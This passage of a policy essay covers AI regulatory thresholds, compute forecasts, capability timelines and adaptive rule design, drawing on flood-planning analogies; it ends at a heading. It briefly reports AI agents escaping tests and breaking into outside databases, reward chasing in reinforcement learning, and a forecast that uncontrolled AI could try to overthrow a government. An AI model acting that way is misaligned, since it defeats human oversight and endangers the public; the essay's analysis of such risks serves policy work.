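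The number of new models above each threshold also rises every year. For 10^25, the medians imply about 32 in 2026 and 48 in 2028. If the threshold instead moves with the largest run, the median stays roughly steady. A threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far has a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, although the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. If it covers only models within a factor of about three, the median is 6 to 8.

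Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, so the result is weaker support than a test on new data would be.

They also admit a selection bias. Their data come from Epoch AI's list of "notable" models, which must be highly cited, expensive, widely used, historically significant or the best of their time at something. Smaller models often don't qualify, so the median forecasts are probably too low, and the 90% intervals don't account for this. The bias should be worst for models far behind the frontier, which by 2028 will include most of those just above 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, but only 156 of them counted as notable. If the same proportion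 applied to models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028, the median forecast would be about 340 instead of 165.

A law could cover more or fewer models than these totals include. The EU doesn't regulate models that are available only in China, for example, and may not treat video generators as general-purpose AI. But companies that modify someone else's model could also take on duties. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but a law might count them separately.

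Epoch AI forecasts that about 30 models will have passed 10^26 by the start of 2027. The forecast is 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and by 2030 the range widens to 61–528. The estimate of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both teams used the same database, so neither estimate independently confirms the other.

### What outsiders can count

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 for which it can't rule that out. The newest models listed date from mid-2025, so the true number in December 2026 must be higher. Second-hand reports are less reliable. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* says the count rose from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks, but Epoch AI had already counted 30 in April 2025. The article also says training compute is growing 44-fold a year, while Epoch AI's dashboard shows fivefold growth.

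Even the original list consists mostly of estimates. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from a model's size and training data or from the hardware used. Where it can't do that, it infers compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute was known, the estimates based on benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Of the 33 models, 12 have estimates within that factor of the threshold, though some of those estimates rest on better evidence than benchmark scores. Another 8 have no numerical estimate.

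Inferring compute from scores also overestimates it for developers with unusually efficient methods, who get high scores from small runs. Epoch AI tries to avoid this by comparing models with others of similar efficiency, and it declined to infer a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because it expected the estimate to be too high.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders had made this mistake. He stated that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and some much less. These included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expected it to speed up as AI takes over more of the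 research.

This is the strongest evidence so far that the efficiency forecast matters in practice. Three years after American officials chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which was then above every known model, Anthropic has trained some of the world's most capable models with less. The disclosure also casts doubt on the figure of roughly 10^27 FLOP that critics of Anthropic's bill have used for leading models. That figure fits the trend in training runs, but evidently not every leading model follows the trend.

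McCandlish concluded that a law whose only threshold is 10^26 could miss capable models, and said that relying on that threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has proposed a 10^25 threshold, which it expects to affect the company more than most developers because it believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals and that more of its models would be covered.

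The statement leaves out a lot that a regulator would want to know. IT之家's report of it gives no figure for any particular model. Because the claim covers only "most" models, the most powerful Claude models could be well above 10^26, especially since the total includes Anthropic's smaller models. The report also leaves unclear whether the figure includes training after the main run, the generation of synthetic data, or the compute used for a larger model whose output helped train a smaller one. The claim doesn't cover unreleased models, and Anthropic doesn't know its competitors' figures.

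The company also has reasons to publicise the claim, which supports its own bill and presents the company as more efficient than its rivals a few weeks after it went public. But it disclosed information that developers usually keep secret, and a listed company would take a serious risk by misstating it. The claim is probably true as worded, but showing how many models a 10^26 threshold misses would require figures for each model, based on a common definition.

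### Compute that the threshold may not count

Much of the compute that makes a model capable is used after pretraining. Developers teach models to write code or solve scientific problems through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. A model that used 6 × 10^25 FLOP in pretraining and 5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed a 10^26 threshold if the law counted the total, 1.1 × 10^26, but not if it counted only pretraining.

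Figures that another Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, published on the same day as McCandlish's statement show how much this can matter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a shared speed limit for the industry based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its main run (lower is better). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of a capability index from Epoch AI:

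| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan warned that limiting pretraining alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase scores if the tasks are badly designed. The proposal would limit loss, but a compute threshold that counted only pretraining would have the same weakness.

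A threshold on training compute doesn't cover the compute a model uses after training. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 get better answers by computing for longer on each question, and Epoch AI says this is why it can't estimate their training compute from their scores. Barnett treats this inference scaling as a separate route to dangerous capability, and notes that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few. Very long computations might still need a large cluster, which governments could monitor.

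Heim and Koessler estimate that techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A regulator who thinks that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP without these techniques should therefore expect it to begin at roughly 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 with them.

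### The critical quantile for a coverage threshold

A regulator can combine these forecasts with a judgment of how bad each error would be, as it would for a flood allowance. Let X be the amount of training compute at which models become dangerous. Nobody knows X, but the regulator can describe it with a probability distribution. Suppose failing to cover a dangerous model is nine times as bad as covering a harmless one.

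Now consider a model trained with t FLOP. It is dangerous if X is t or less. Covering it is worthwhile if

9 × P(X ≤ t) > 1 × P(X > t)

which is true whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 10. The threshold therefore belongs at the 10th percentile of X. A flood allowance with the same cost ratio belongs at the 90th.

For example, suppose X has a median of 10^26 FLOP and its logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The 10th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the median, so the threshold is 10^(26 − 1.28), or about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of California's. The next table shows how the threshold changes with the cost ratio and the uncertainty.

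| Cost of a missed dangerous model : an unneeded burden | Percentile of X | Threshold, standard deviation of half an order | Threshold, standard deviation of one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50th | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 4 : 1 | 20th | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 9 : 1 | 10th | 2.3 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| 19 : 1 | 5th | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 99 : 1 | 1st | 6.9 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^23 |

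Under this forecast, a legislature that chooses 10^26 treats missing a dangerous model as no worse than burdening a harmless one. That would be odd in a law about catastrophic risk, so a legislature that wants 10^26 should believe that danger begins well above it. The table also shows that better evidence would benefit developers. If missing a dangerous model is treated as nine times as bad as burdening a harmless one, halving the uncertainty would raise the threshold more than fourfold, even if the median stayed the same.

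The formula doesn't depend on how many models are near the threshold. For each model, the regulator weighs the same two risks, missing a dangerous model and burdening a safe one, so covering 200 models instead of 20 is right if each has more than a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous. On this reasoning, Kumar and Manning's forecast alone would not justify raising the threshold.

The efficiency forecast does change the threshold, because it moves the whole distribution. If efficiency triples every year, the 10th percentile falls from 5.2 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^23 in three years. A law that can't change in that time has to set a threshold between those values, which will be too strict at first and too lax later. Disclosures like McCandlish's can also move the median. A regulator who lowered the median from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 in response would have to cut the threshold by the same factor, to about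 1.6 × 10^24.

### What the calculation assumes

The median and standard deviation above are invented, and a real regulator would have to get them from experts who disagree. The calculation also assumes that a single amount of compute separates harmless models from dangerous ones, but a small model trained on DNA sequences may be more dangerous than a much larger one that generates video.

Another assumption is that covering a dangerous model prevents all of the harm. If the law's duties would prevent only a third of it, the effective cost ratio falls from 9 to 3, and the threshold moves to the 25th percentile, or about 2 × 10^25. A law that only requires reports imposes a low burden, but it may also prevent less harm, so the case for wide coverage may be weaker than the low burden suggests.

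The harm from a miss may vary too. If the ratio of 9 to 1 describes a model just past the point where danger begins, a model far beyond that point would probably do more damage, which is a reason to set a lower threshold. Developers can also respond to the law by stopping just short of the threshold and spending more on techniques that it doesn't count. Models just below the threshold would then be more dangerous than forecast, which is another reason to set it lower.

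### When the regulator is short of staff

The number of models matters if the regulator can't review them all. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 40 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2027 and 23 above 10^26. Suppose an agency can properly examine 20 models a year. If compute is its only guide to danger, it should examine the 20 trained with the most compute, so its working threshold will be slightly above 10^26 FLOP, whatever threshold the formula gives.

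Raising the threshold to match a small staff gives up a benefit that the agency can estimate. In the example, a model at 10^26 has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If an unneeded burden counts as one unit and a missed dangerous model as nine, reviewing the model avoids an expected loss of 4.5 units and imposes an expected burden of 0.5, for a net benefit of 4. The agency should therefore hire more reviewers as long as an extra review costs it less than 4 units. Before raising the threshold, a legislature should compare the lost benefit with the price of a larger staff.

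If the legislature lowers the threshold without hiring anyone, the agency may have so little time for each review that it misses dangerous models it would otherwise have caught. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either expand their capacity and lighten the duties for less risky models, or exclude some models. Lighter duties fit the calculation better. An incident report takes up little of the agency's time until something goes wrong, so the shortage of reviewers doesn't justify exempting a model from reporting.

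California is trying to add testing capacity from outside government. The Governor has ordered state agencies to speed up implementation of two new laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and another creating a register of AI auditors. If these organisations can do most of the testing, the state will have less need to base its threshold on the size of its own staff.

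## How do forecasts of AI capability enter the law?

Forecasts of AI capability matter mainly for deciding when a law's duties should start, while forecasts of training compute help decide which models it covers. The start date determines how long regulators have to hire staff, write standards and license evaluators. Choosing one means making an assumption about future capability, even if lawmakers consult no forecast. They rarely put a capability forecast into the statute itself. California's SB 53 does include a finding about future risks from smaller companies' models, but the finding has no date, and no duty starts if it comes true.

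### Start dates and lead time

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. New York allowed about 13 months, until January 2027. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, but Tam reports that the independent audits begin in 2028, at least 17 months later.

California's next law could start at very different times depending on how the legislature passes it. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that campaigns on AI risk, sets out the options:

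| Route | Votes needed | When the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill passed in 2027 | Simple majority | January 2028 |
| Special session called by the governor | Simple majority | About three months after the session ends |
| Urgency measure | Two-thirds of both houses | On signature |

Wiblin wants one of the quicker routes because he thinks that in summer 2027 AI systems might start doing essentially all the work of developing their successors. If so, an ordinary bill would be about six months late.

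California has already lost some time. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor's September order revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024, including outside safety evaluators and a "kill switch" for emergencies. If an ordinary bill enacts these measures, they will take effect more than three years after the veto.

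### A range from 2027 to 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Anthropic polled its own staff and US adults in August and published the results in October, which NDTV summarised in *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The earliest date comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

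| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours | Median of 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters |
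| Anthropic's survey, in NDTV | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expect it |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone are worth more to a company than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The forecasts of 2027 and 2050 could both be right, because AI might take over AI research long before it outperforms people in every occupation, including law and accounting. But if automated research made progress many times faster, AI would probably master the other occupations within a few years, so anyone who accepts both dates must expect only a modest speed-up. Legislators need a forecast of the narrower milestone for a law on the dangers of AI-run research, while the broader one is more useful for a law on unemployment.

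The 2050 date also assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that it had arrived, and the median expert gave only an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, that expert puts the chance at 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050. The overall chance is therefore about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and reaches 50% only around 2057. For a regulator who considers a late rule much worse than an early one, the 20% chance by 2039 matters more than the median date.

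Anthropic's 91% is the share of staff who expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, not the probability that it will. If every employee thought such a discovery was 60% likely, a poll could find that all of them expected it. The public's share rose to 44% in a September poll. Staff and public mostly agree about what AI can do now but disagree about how fast it will improve. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thinks AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would.

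### Task lengths and short-timeline models

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that this length, at 50% reliability, rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, doubling about every four and a half months. At that rate, task length would grow sixteenfold in the year and a half between Illinois's vote and its first audits.

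The trend is easy to measure but hard to convert into a date for a law. The tasks are mostly in software, where a computer can check the answer, and nobody knows what task length would mean that AI can run a research programme. The AI Futures Project therefore added a second method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. This method forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

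The method starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date for the automated coder is May 2028.

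The forecast date varies by two years depending on the starting figures, largely because of disagreement about how useful AI is today. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average uplift of 4, and the staff surveys imply a doubling time of about three and a half months. Those two figures bring the date forward to about May 2027. An earlier METR study found an uplift of at most 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 and keeping the five-month doubling time gives May 2029.

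In the autumn, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027 because of these findings.

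The group's forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This makes them useful to a legislator who wants to know what would happen without a law. If a law then delays a milestone, the delay won't show that the forecast was wrong.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI more than once. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) collected predictions from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

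The institute's 2026 survey was out of date by about the time it closed. When it opened on 20 April, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success took a human 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. At the recent doubling rate, AI would reach eight hours about six months after that, but the median expert had expected it to do so in 2030.

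The short-timeline forecasters at first expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). After METR's report, the group calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the original scenario.

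Other specialists were surprised too. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Based on this record, a legislator should move the panel's dates earlier, but how much earlier is unclear. Most of the checked predictions concern mathematics and programming, where AI has advanced fastest. They are weaker evidence about whether AI will replace professionals in every office occupation by 2050. The short-timeline group has been more accurate on programming, but it shifted its dates by more than a year during 2026, which is longer than New York's lead time.

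### What the forecasters have at stake

IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that the median Anthropic employee surveyed expects AI to be able to do 95% of the work of building a new model by the end of 2030. Anthropic's staff have better information than the public, since the article notes that they often try models before release. But the company sells AI, and investors value it partly on what they expect its models to do. It isn't clear whether forecasting a short timeline serves the company's interest, because a short timeline attracts regulators as well as investors.

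The AI Futures Project publishes proposals for slowing AI down, and a short timeline makes them more urgent. METR depends on AI companies for access. CalMatters reports that a METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version of METR's report. A regulator that used the figure would depend on the regulated company for the most important evidence, as Japan's nuclear regulator depended on TEPCO for tsunami estimates.

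The Forecasting Research Institute has less at stake in any particular date, but its presentation of its research has caused disputes. It corrected its account of an earlier survey question after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected that the question asked what the panel would later conclude, not what would happen. The question about 2050 is worded similarly. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound too confident about AI's forecasting ability. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has its own reason to want human forecasters to stay ahead of AI.

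### The evidence dilemma

Governments facing this spread of forecasts often describe their position as an evidence dilemma. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. (One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.)

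California began with a law that generates evidence about AI risk. In 2025 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argued that policymakers should count predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm, but it didn't choose a timeline. SB 53 then required companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that companies would spend their time on "hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That objection is much weaker now because, within a year, AI models had broken into outside databases.

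SB 53 produces evidence slowly. California will publish its first annual summary of incidents in 2027. Bengio and colleagues, who write the International AI Safety Report, already found a yearly cycle too slow in 2025 and began issuing updates in between. SB 53 also requires reports only of incidents involving death, injury or an actual catastrophe, which leaves out many cases of AI agents escaping from tests. Those cases are some of the best evidence about how soon stricter rules will be needed.

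Some governments use scenarios instead of a single forecast. In 2023 Britain's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from one in which AI disappoints to others in which systems are highly capable and unpredictable. It presented them as plausible futures, not predictions. They can help officials notice what a plan leaves out, but, as with California's High scenario for sea level, officials can't use them to set a start date without judging how likely each one is.

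In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) take an approach closer to robust decision making, looking for policies that work tolerably on several trajectories. They also note that basic data are missing, because AI companies don't systematically report how much of their research AI does or how much computing power they give it.

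### California's proposed cap on AI-run research

California's November 2026 recommendations would fill that gap and go further. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share AI systems use for AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes as AI designing its own successor without human input.

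The legislature would give an agency the authority now and let it make its own forecast later, using the companies' quarterly reports, so legislators wouldn't have to choose between 2027 and 2050. If AI-run research proved slow, the state would never use the power, and the only burden on companies would be the reporting.

A cap on the share of computing power that a company may use for AI-run research allows more research as the company's computing power grows. If the cap is 10% and total computing power triples in a year, the amount allowed for this research also triples, and better algorithms make each unit more productive. To hold AI-run research steady, the state would have to keep lowering the percentage. Wiblin, who supports the cap, worries that companies will relabel AI research as something else unless the law defines it well. He also expects lawsuits over free speech and over the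 state's power to regulate activity beyond its borders.

The cap may not make it into a bill. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, welcomed the recommendations on standards, independent checks, incident reports and emergency shutdowns, but didn't mention the cap.

In an outline for legislation published on 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic raised the possibility of making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If each model has to wait for the one before it, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however fast the research becomes. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, considers this "too fast" and says it would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026).

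### Should the shortest timeline decide?

Wiblin argues that any measure to slow recursive self-improvement must be in place within three to nine months, or it may come too late to matter. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also wants immediate action. He thinks that AI systems out of human control could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and that developers should slow down now, until they have the security and governance to brake harder later. (He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.)

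A legislator can reasonably act on the shortest timeline without thinking it likely. Suppose each month a rule is late is nine times as bad as each month it is early. By the same reasoning as for floor heights, the rule should be in force once there is a 10% chance that the danger has arrived. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, which implies a chance above 50%. If a legislator gives their forecast a weight of one in five and assumes that every other forecast rules out 2027, the combined chance is still above 10%.

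One objection to legislating quickly is that a rushed law may be bad and may last. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, support preparing for automated AI research. But in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written with five colleagues, they are unsure whether slowing that research would do more good than harm, partly because governments may regulate it badly. They favour measures that have few downsides even if automated research never becomes dangerous.

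The strength of this reply depends on whether the legislature can correct its mistakes. Let p be the chance that the danger arrives before an ordinary law would take effect, and assume that a late law prevents nothing. Let q be the protection a rushed law gives, as a share of what a carefully drafted one would give.

- If nobody can ever fix the rushed law, it always provides q, while the careful law provides full protection with probability 1 − p. Rushing is better only if q is greater than 1 − p. When p is 10%, the rushed law has to be more than 90% as good.
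- If the legislature replaces the rushed law with the careful one in January 2028, rushing adds protection in the meantime and loses none later. It is then worthwhile unless the temporary law costs more than the harm it prevents.

The assumption that a late law prevents nothing favours Wiblin. A law that takes effect in January 2028 could still restrain later models, unless progress in the months before had been extremely fast or a catastrophe had already happened. The AI Futures Project's August update lowered the probability of very fast progress in its forecasting model, because companies need time to train a new AI model before they benefit from a new method.

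The history of other thresholds suggests that legislatures correct some mistakes much faster than others. American presidents repeatedly raised the export limit on computers, but the unit of measurement stayed in use for eight years after experts criticised it. California has moved quickly on AI so far, adding two laws on independent checks a year after SB 53.

The short timelines are therefore a good reason to pass the reporting duties and the emergency shutdown power by a quick route. Neither depends on a precise number, and the legislature could revise both in 2028. The case is weaker for the cap, which needs a definition of AI research that companies can't easily evade, and legislatures seem to be slowest at fixing definitions. But a legislator who agrees with Lifland that p is above 50% should accept even a cap that works half as well as a carefully drafted one.

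Passing a law quickly also doesn't guarantee that anyone can enforce it in time. Wiblin concedes that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every major developer in depth, and state agencies still have to recruit the people who would license them. An urgency measure signed in March 2027 might therefore have little effect by the summer unless the legislature funds the staff at the same time.

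## Can a rule be written so that less depends on the forecast?

A law that depends on a doubtful forecast does less damage if its numbers can change later. Legislators can tie the next regulatory step to a measurement, schedule a review, let a threshold move with the technology, or base the legal test on something other than the quantity being forecast. They can also set in advance how severe a scenario officials must plan for. All of these designs still need a forecast, though usually a narrower one.

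### Staged plans with measured triggers

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that closes the river against storm surges, has protected London since 1982. Its designers planned for conditions up to 2030. When the Environment Agency finished its project to plan for the rest of the century, scientists thought extreme water levels would most likely rise by 90 centimetres by 2100 but could rise by 2.7 metres.

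*How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* (Reeder and Ranger) describes how the Agency avoided choosing between these figures. Planners worked out the water level at which each part of the defences would stop working, and which measures could deal with each level. Improving the existing barrier would cope with a rise of about 2.3 metres. The worst case would need a new kind of barrier that can close on ordinary high tides as well as in storms. Raising the river walls would delay the need for either option, so the Thames Estuary 2100 plan started with the walls and left the choice of barrier for later.

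The project started with a worst case of 4.2 metres. When scientists cut it to 2.7 metres, the near-term steps stayed the same, whereas a fixed allowance set by minimax regret would have fallen.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) turned this kind of planning into a general method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Analysts simulate many futures to estimate each measure's "sell-by date", when it will stop meeting the plan's objectives. They then draw the measures like lines on a metro map, with stations where planners can switch from one measure to another. The plan specifies what to monitor and the value, or trigger, at which the next measure starts.

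The trigger has to come well before the date of need. For example, the Thames plan allows an average of 50 barrier closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream would let the operators close it less often, but the walls must be ready before the average reaches 50. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, find the latest moment for a decision by counting back from the limit by the lead time, which covers study, preparation and building. If closures grow steadily, the rule is

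trigger = limit − yearly growth × lead time

| Growth in closures | Trigger, 10-year lead time | Trigger, 20-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 more each year | 40 a year | 30 a year |
| 1.5 more each year | 35 | 20 |
| 2 more each year | 30 | 10 |

Suppose planners expect closures to grow by one a year and need 20 years to build new walls, so they set the trigger at 30 closures a year to have the walls ready at 50. If closures grow by two a year instead, they reach 50 ten years after the trigger, and the walls are ten years late. Planners therefore still need a forecast, but only of the growth in closures over the next 20 years. Since being late is usually worse than being early, they should use a high quantile of that growth.

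Measurement also takes time. In the stormy winter of 2013–14 the barrier closed 50 times, mostly because the river was high, and Carbon Brief noted that the weather might be a one-off. Averaging over ten years smooths out such winters, but the average lags about four and a half years behind a rising trend. The Environment Agency monitors the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, so more years can pass before anyone acts. Planners should add all these delays to the lead time.

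The plan's first full update shows how uncertain lead times are. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* keeps 2070 as the date when a new or improved barrier must be working but moves the decision from 2050 to 2040, which raises the assumed lead time from 20 years to 30. Planners could have predicted this from the existing barrier and walls, which took 30 years to plan and build after the 1953 flood, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008).

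The update also moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, although closures had not reached any limit. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, attribute the change to a better forecast, from a new simulation that accounts for multi-year cycles in the tides. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (London Climate Change Partnership, 2023) reports that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan expected.

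The new dates may already be too late. According to IET, the British engineering institution, officials told the Financial Times in August 2026 that the barrier would need replacing between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion. Rosanes adds in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that heavier use than expected has worn the gates. With a 30-year lead time, the decision would be due between 2020 and 2030 instead of by 2040. Greenwich Wire (2026) cites the same newspaper report's forecast that closures will reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the upstream walls. The Agency says it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

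The original plan still had an advantage over a single fixed design from 2012, which would have faced the same wear with fewer alternatives ready. But the next stage must be funded when it is due, and IET had already reported that the plan, which it estimated would cost £16 billion, had a funding gap.

A trigger for AI rules would have to be set much further below the level of concern, because AI capability grows exponentially. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four and a half months, it grows about 14-fold in the 17 months that Illinois allowed before its first audits. A state that wanted audits running before AI could do month-long tasks (about 160 working hours) would have to pass the law when AI could do 12-hour tasks. If the doubling time were three and a half months, the state would have to pass it when AI could do tasks of five or six hours.

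The choice of what to measure also matters. Haasnoot and her co-authors note that outside causes, such as sea level, often give an earlier and clearer signal than effects, such as flood damage, but that effects may do more to convince the people who must act. Training compute (a cause) and security incidents (an effect) differ in the same way.

### Scheduled reviews

A legislature can also order an agency to review a threshold by a set date. The US Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its national air-quality standards at least every five years, and revise them if appropriate, as the environmental lawyer Walke (2025) explained to a House committee. The standards limit six common pollutants, including ozone, lead and fine particles.

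GAO's *Air Quality Standards* found that the EPA had reviewed and updated only one of its six air quality standards by the end of 1980, the first legal deadline. The agency finished two others four years late and expected to complete the last three in 1989. GAO blamed the delays partly on the time that internal and external reviews take.

Later reviews also missed their deadlines. The EPA reviewed its standard for fine particles in 2006 and revised it in January 2013, partly because of a court order, according to Esworthy's *Air Quality* (2015). It completed the next review in December 2020, almost eight years later. In 2018 the agency had announced ways to speed up its reviews and disbanded a panel of scientists that advised on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards*. An agency can thus meet a deadline by examining the evidence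 less thoroughly.

The longest gap was for lead. The EPA set a limit in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90% under a court-ordered deadline. That is a poor record for a five-year cycle, but the gap might have been longer without the legal duty. Citizens can sue the EPA for missing a deadline. It is much harder to sue the European Commission for not amending the AI Act's compute threshold, because the Act requires it to do so only "when necessary". California's SB 53 requires a yearly report, but the legislature can ignore it.

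Scheduled reviews also draw opposition from people who expect them only to tighten standards. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the Clean Air Act as a ratchet whose mandates become ever more stringent. In 2025 a House Republican prepared a bill to lengthen the review cycle to ten years and let the EPA consider whether areas could attain a standard, according to E&E News' *House GOP introducing bills to overhaul Clean Air Act*.

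With a review clause, the regulator needs a forecast only up to the next revision. It is safest to assume that revisions will come only as often as agencies have managed in practice, which for fine particles was every six to eight years. That is far too long for training compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a threshold set for the middle of the review cycle is wrong at the start and end by a factor of 1.7 for a one-year cycle, 5 for a three-year cycle, and 81 for an eight-year cycle.

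### Lines that move with the technology

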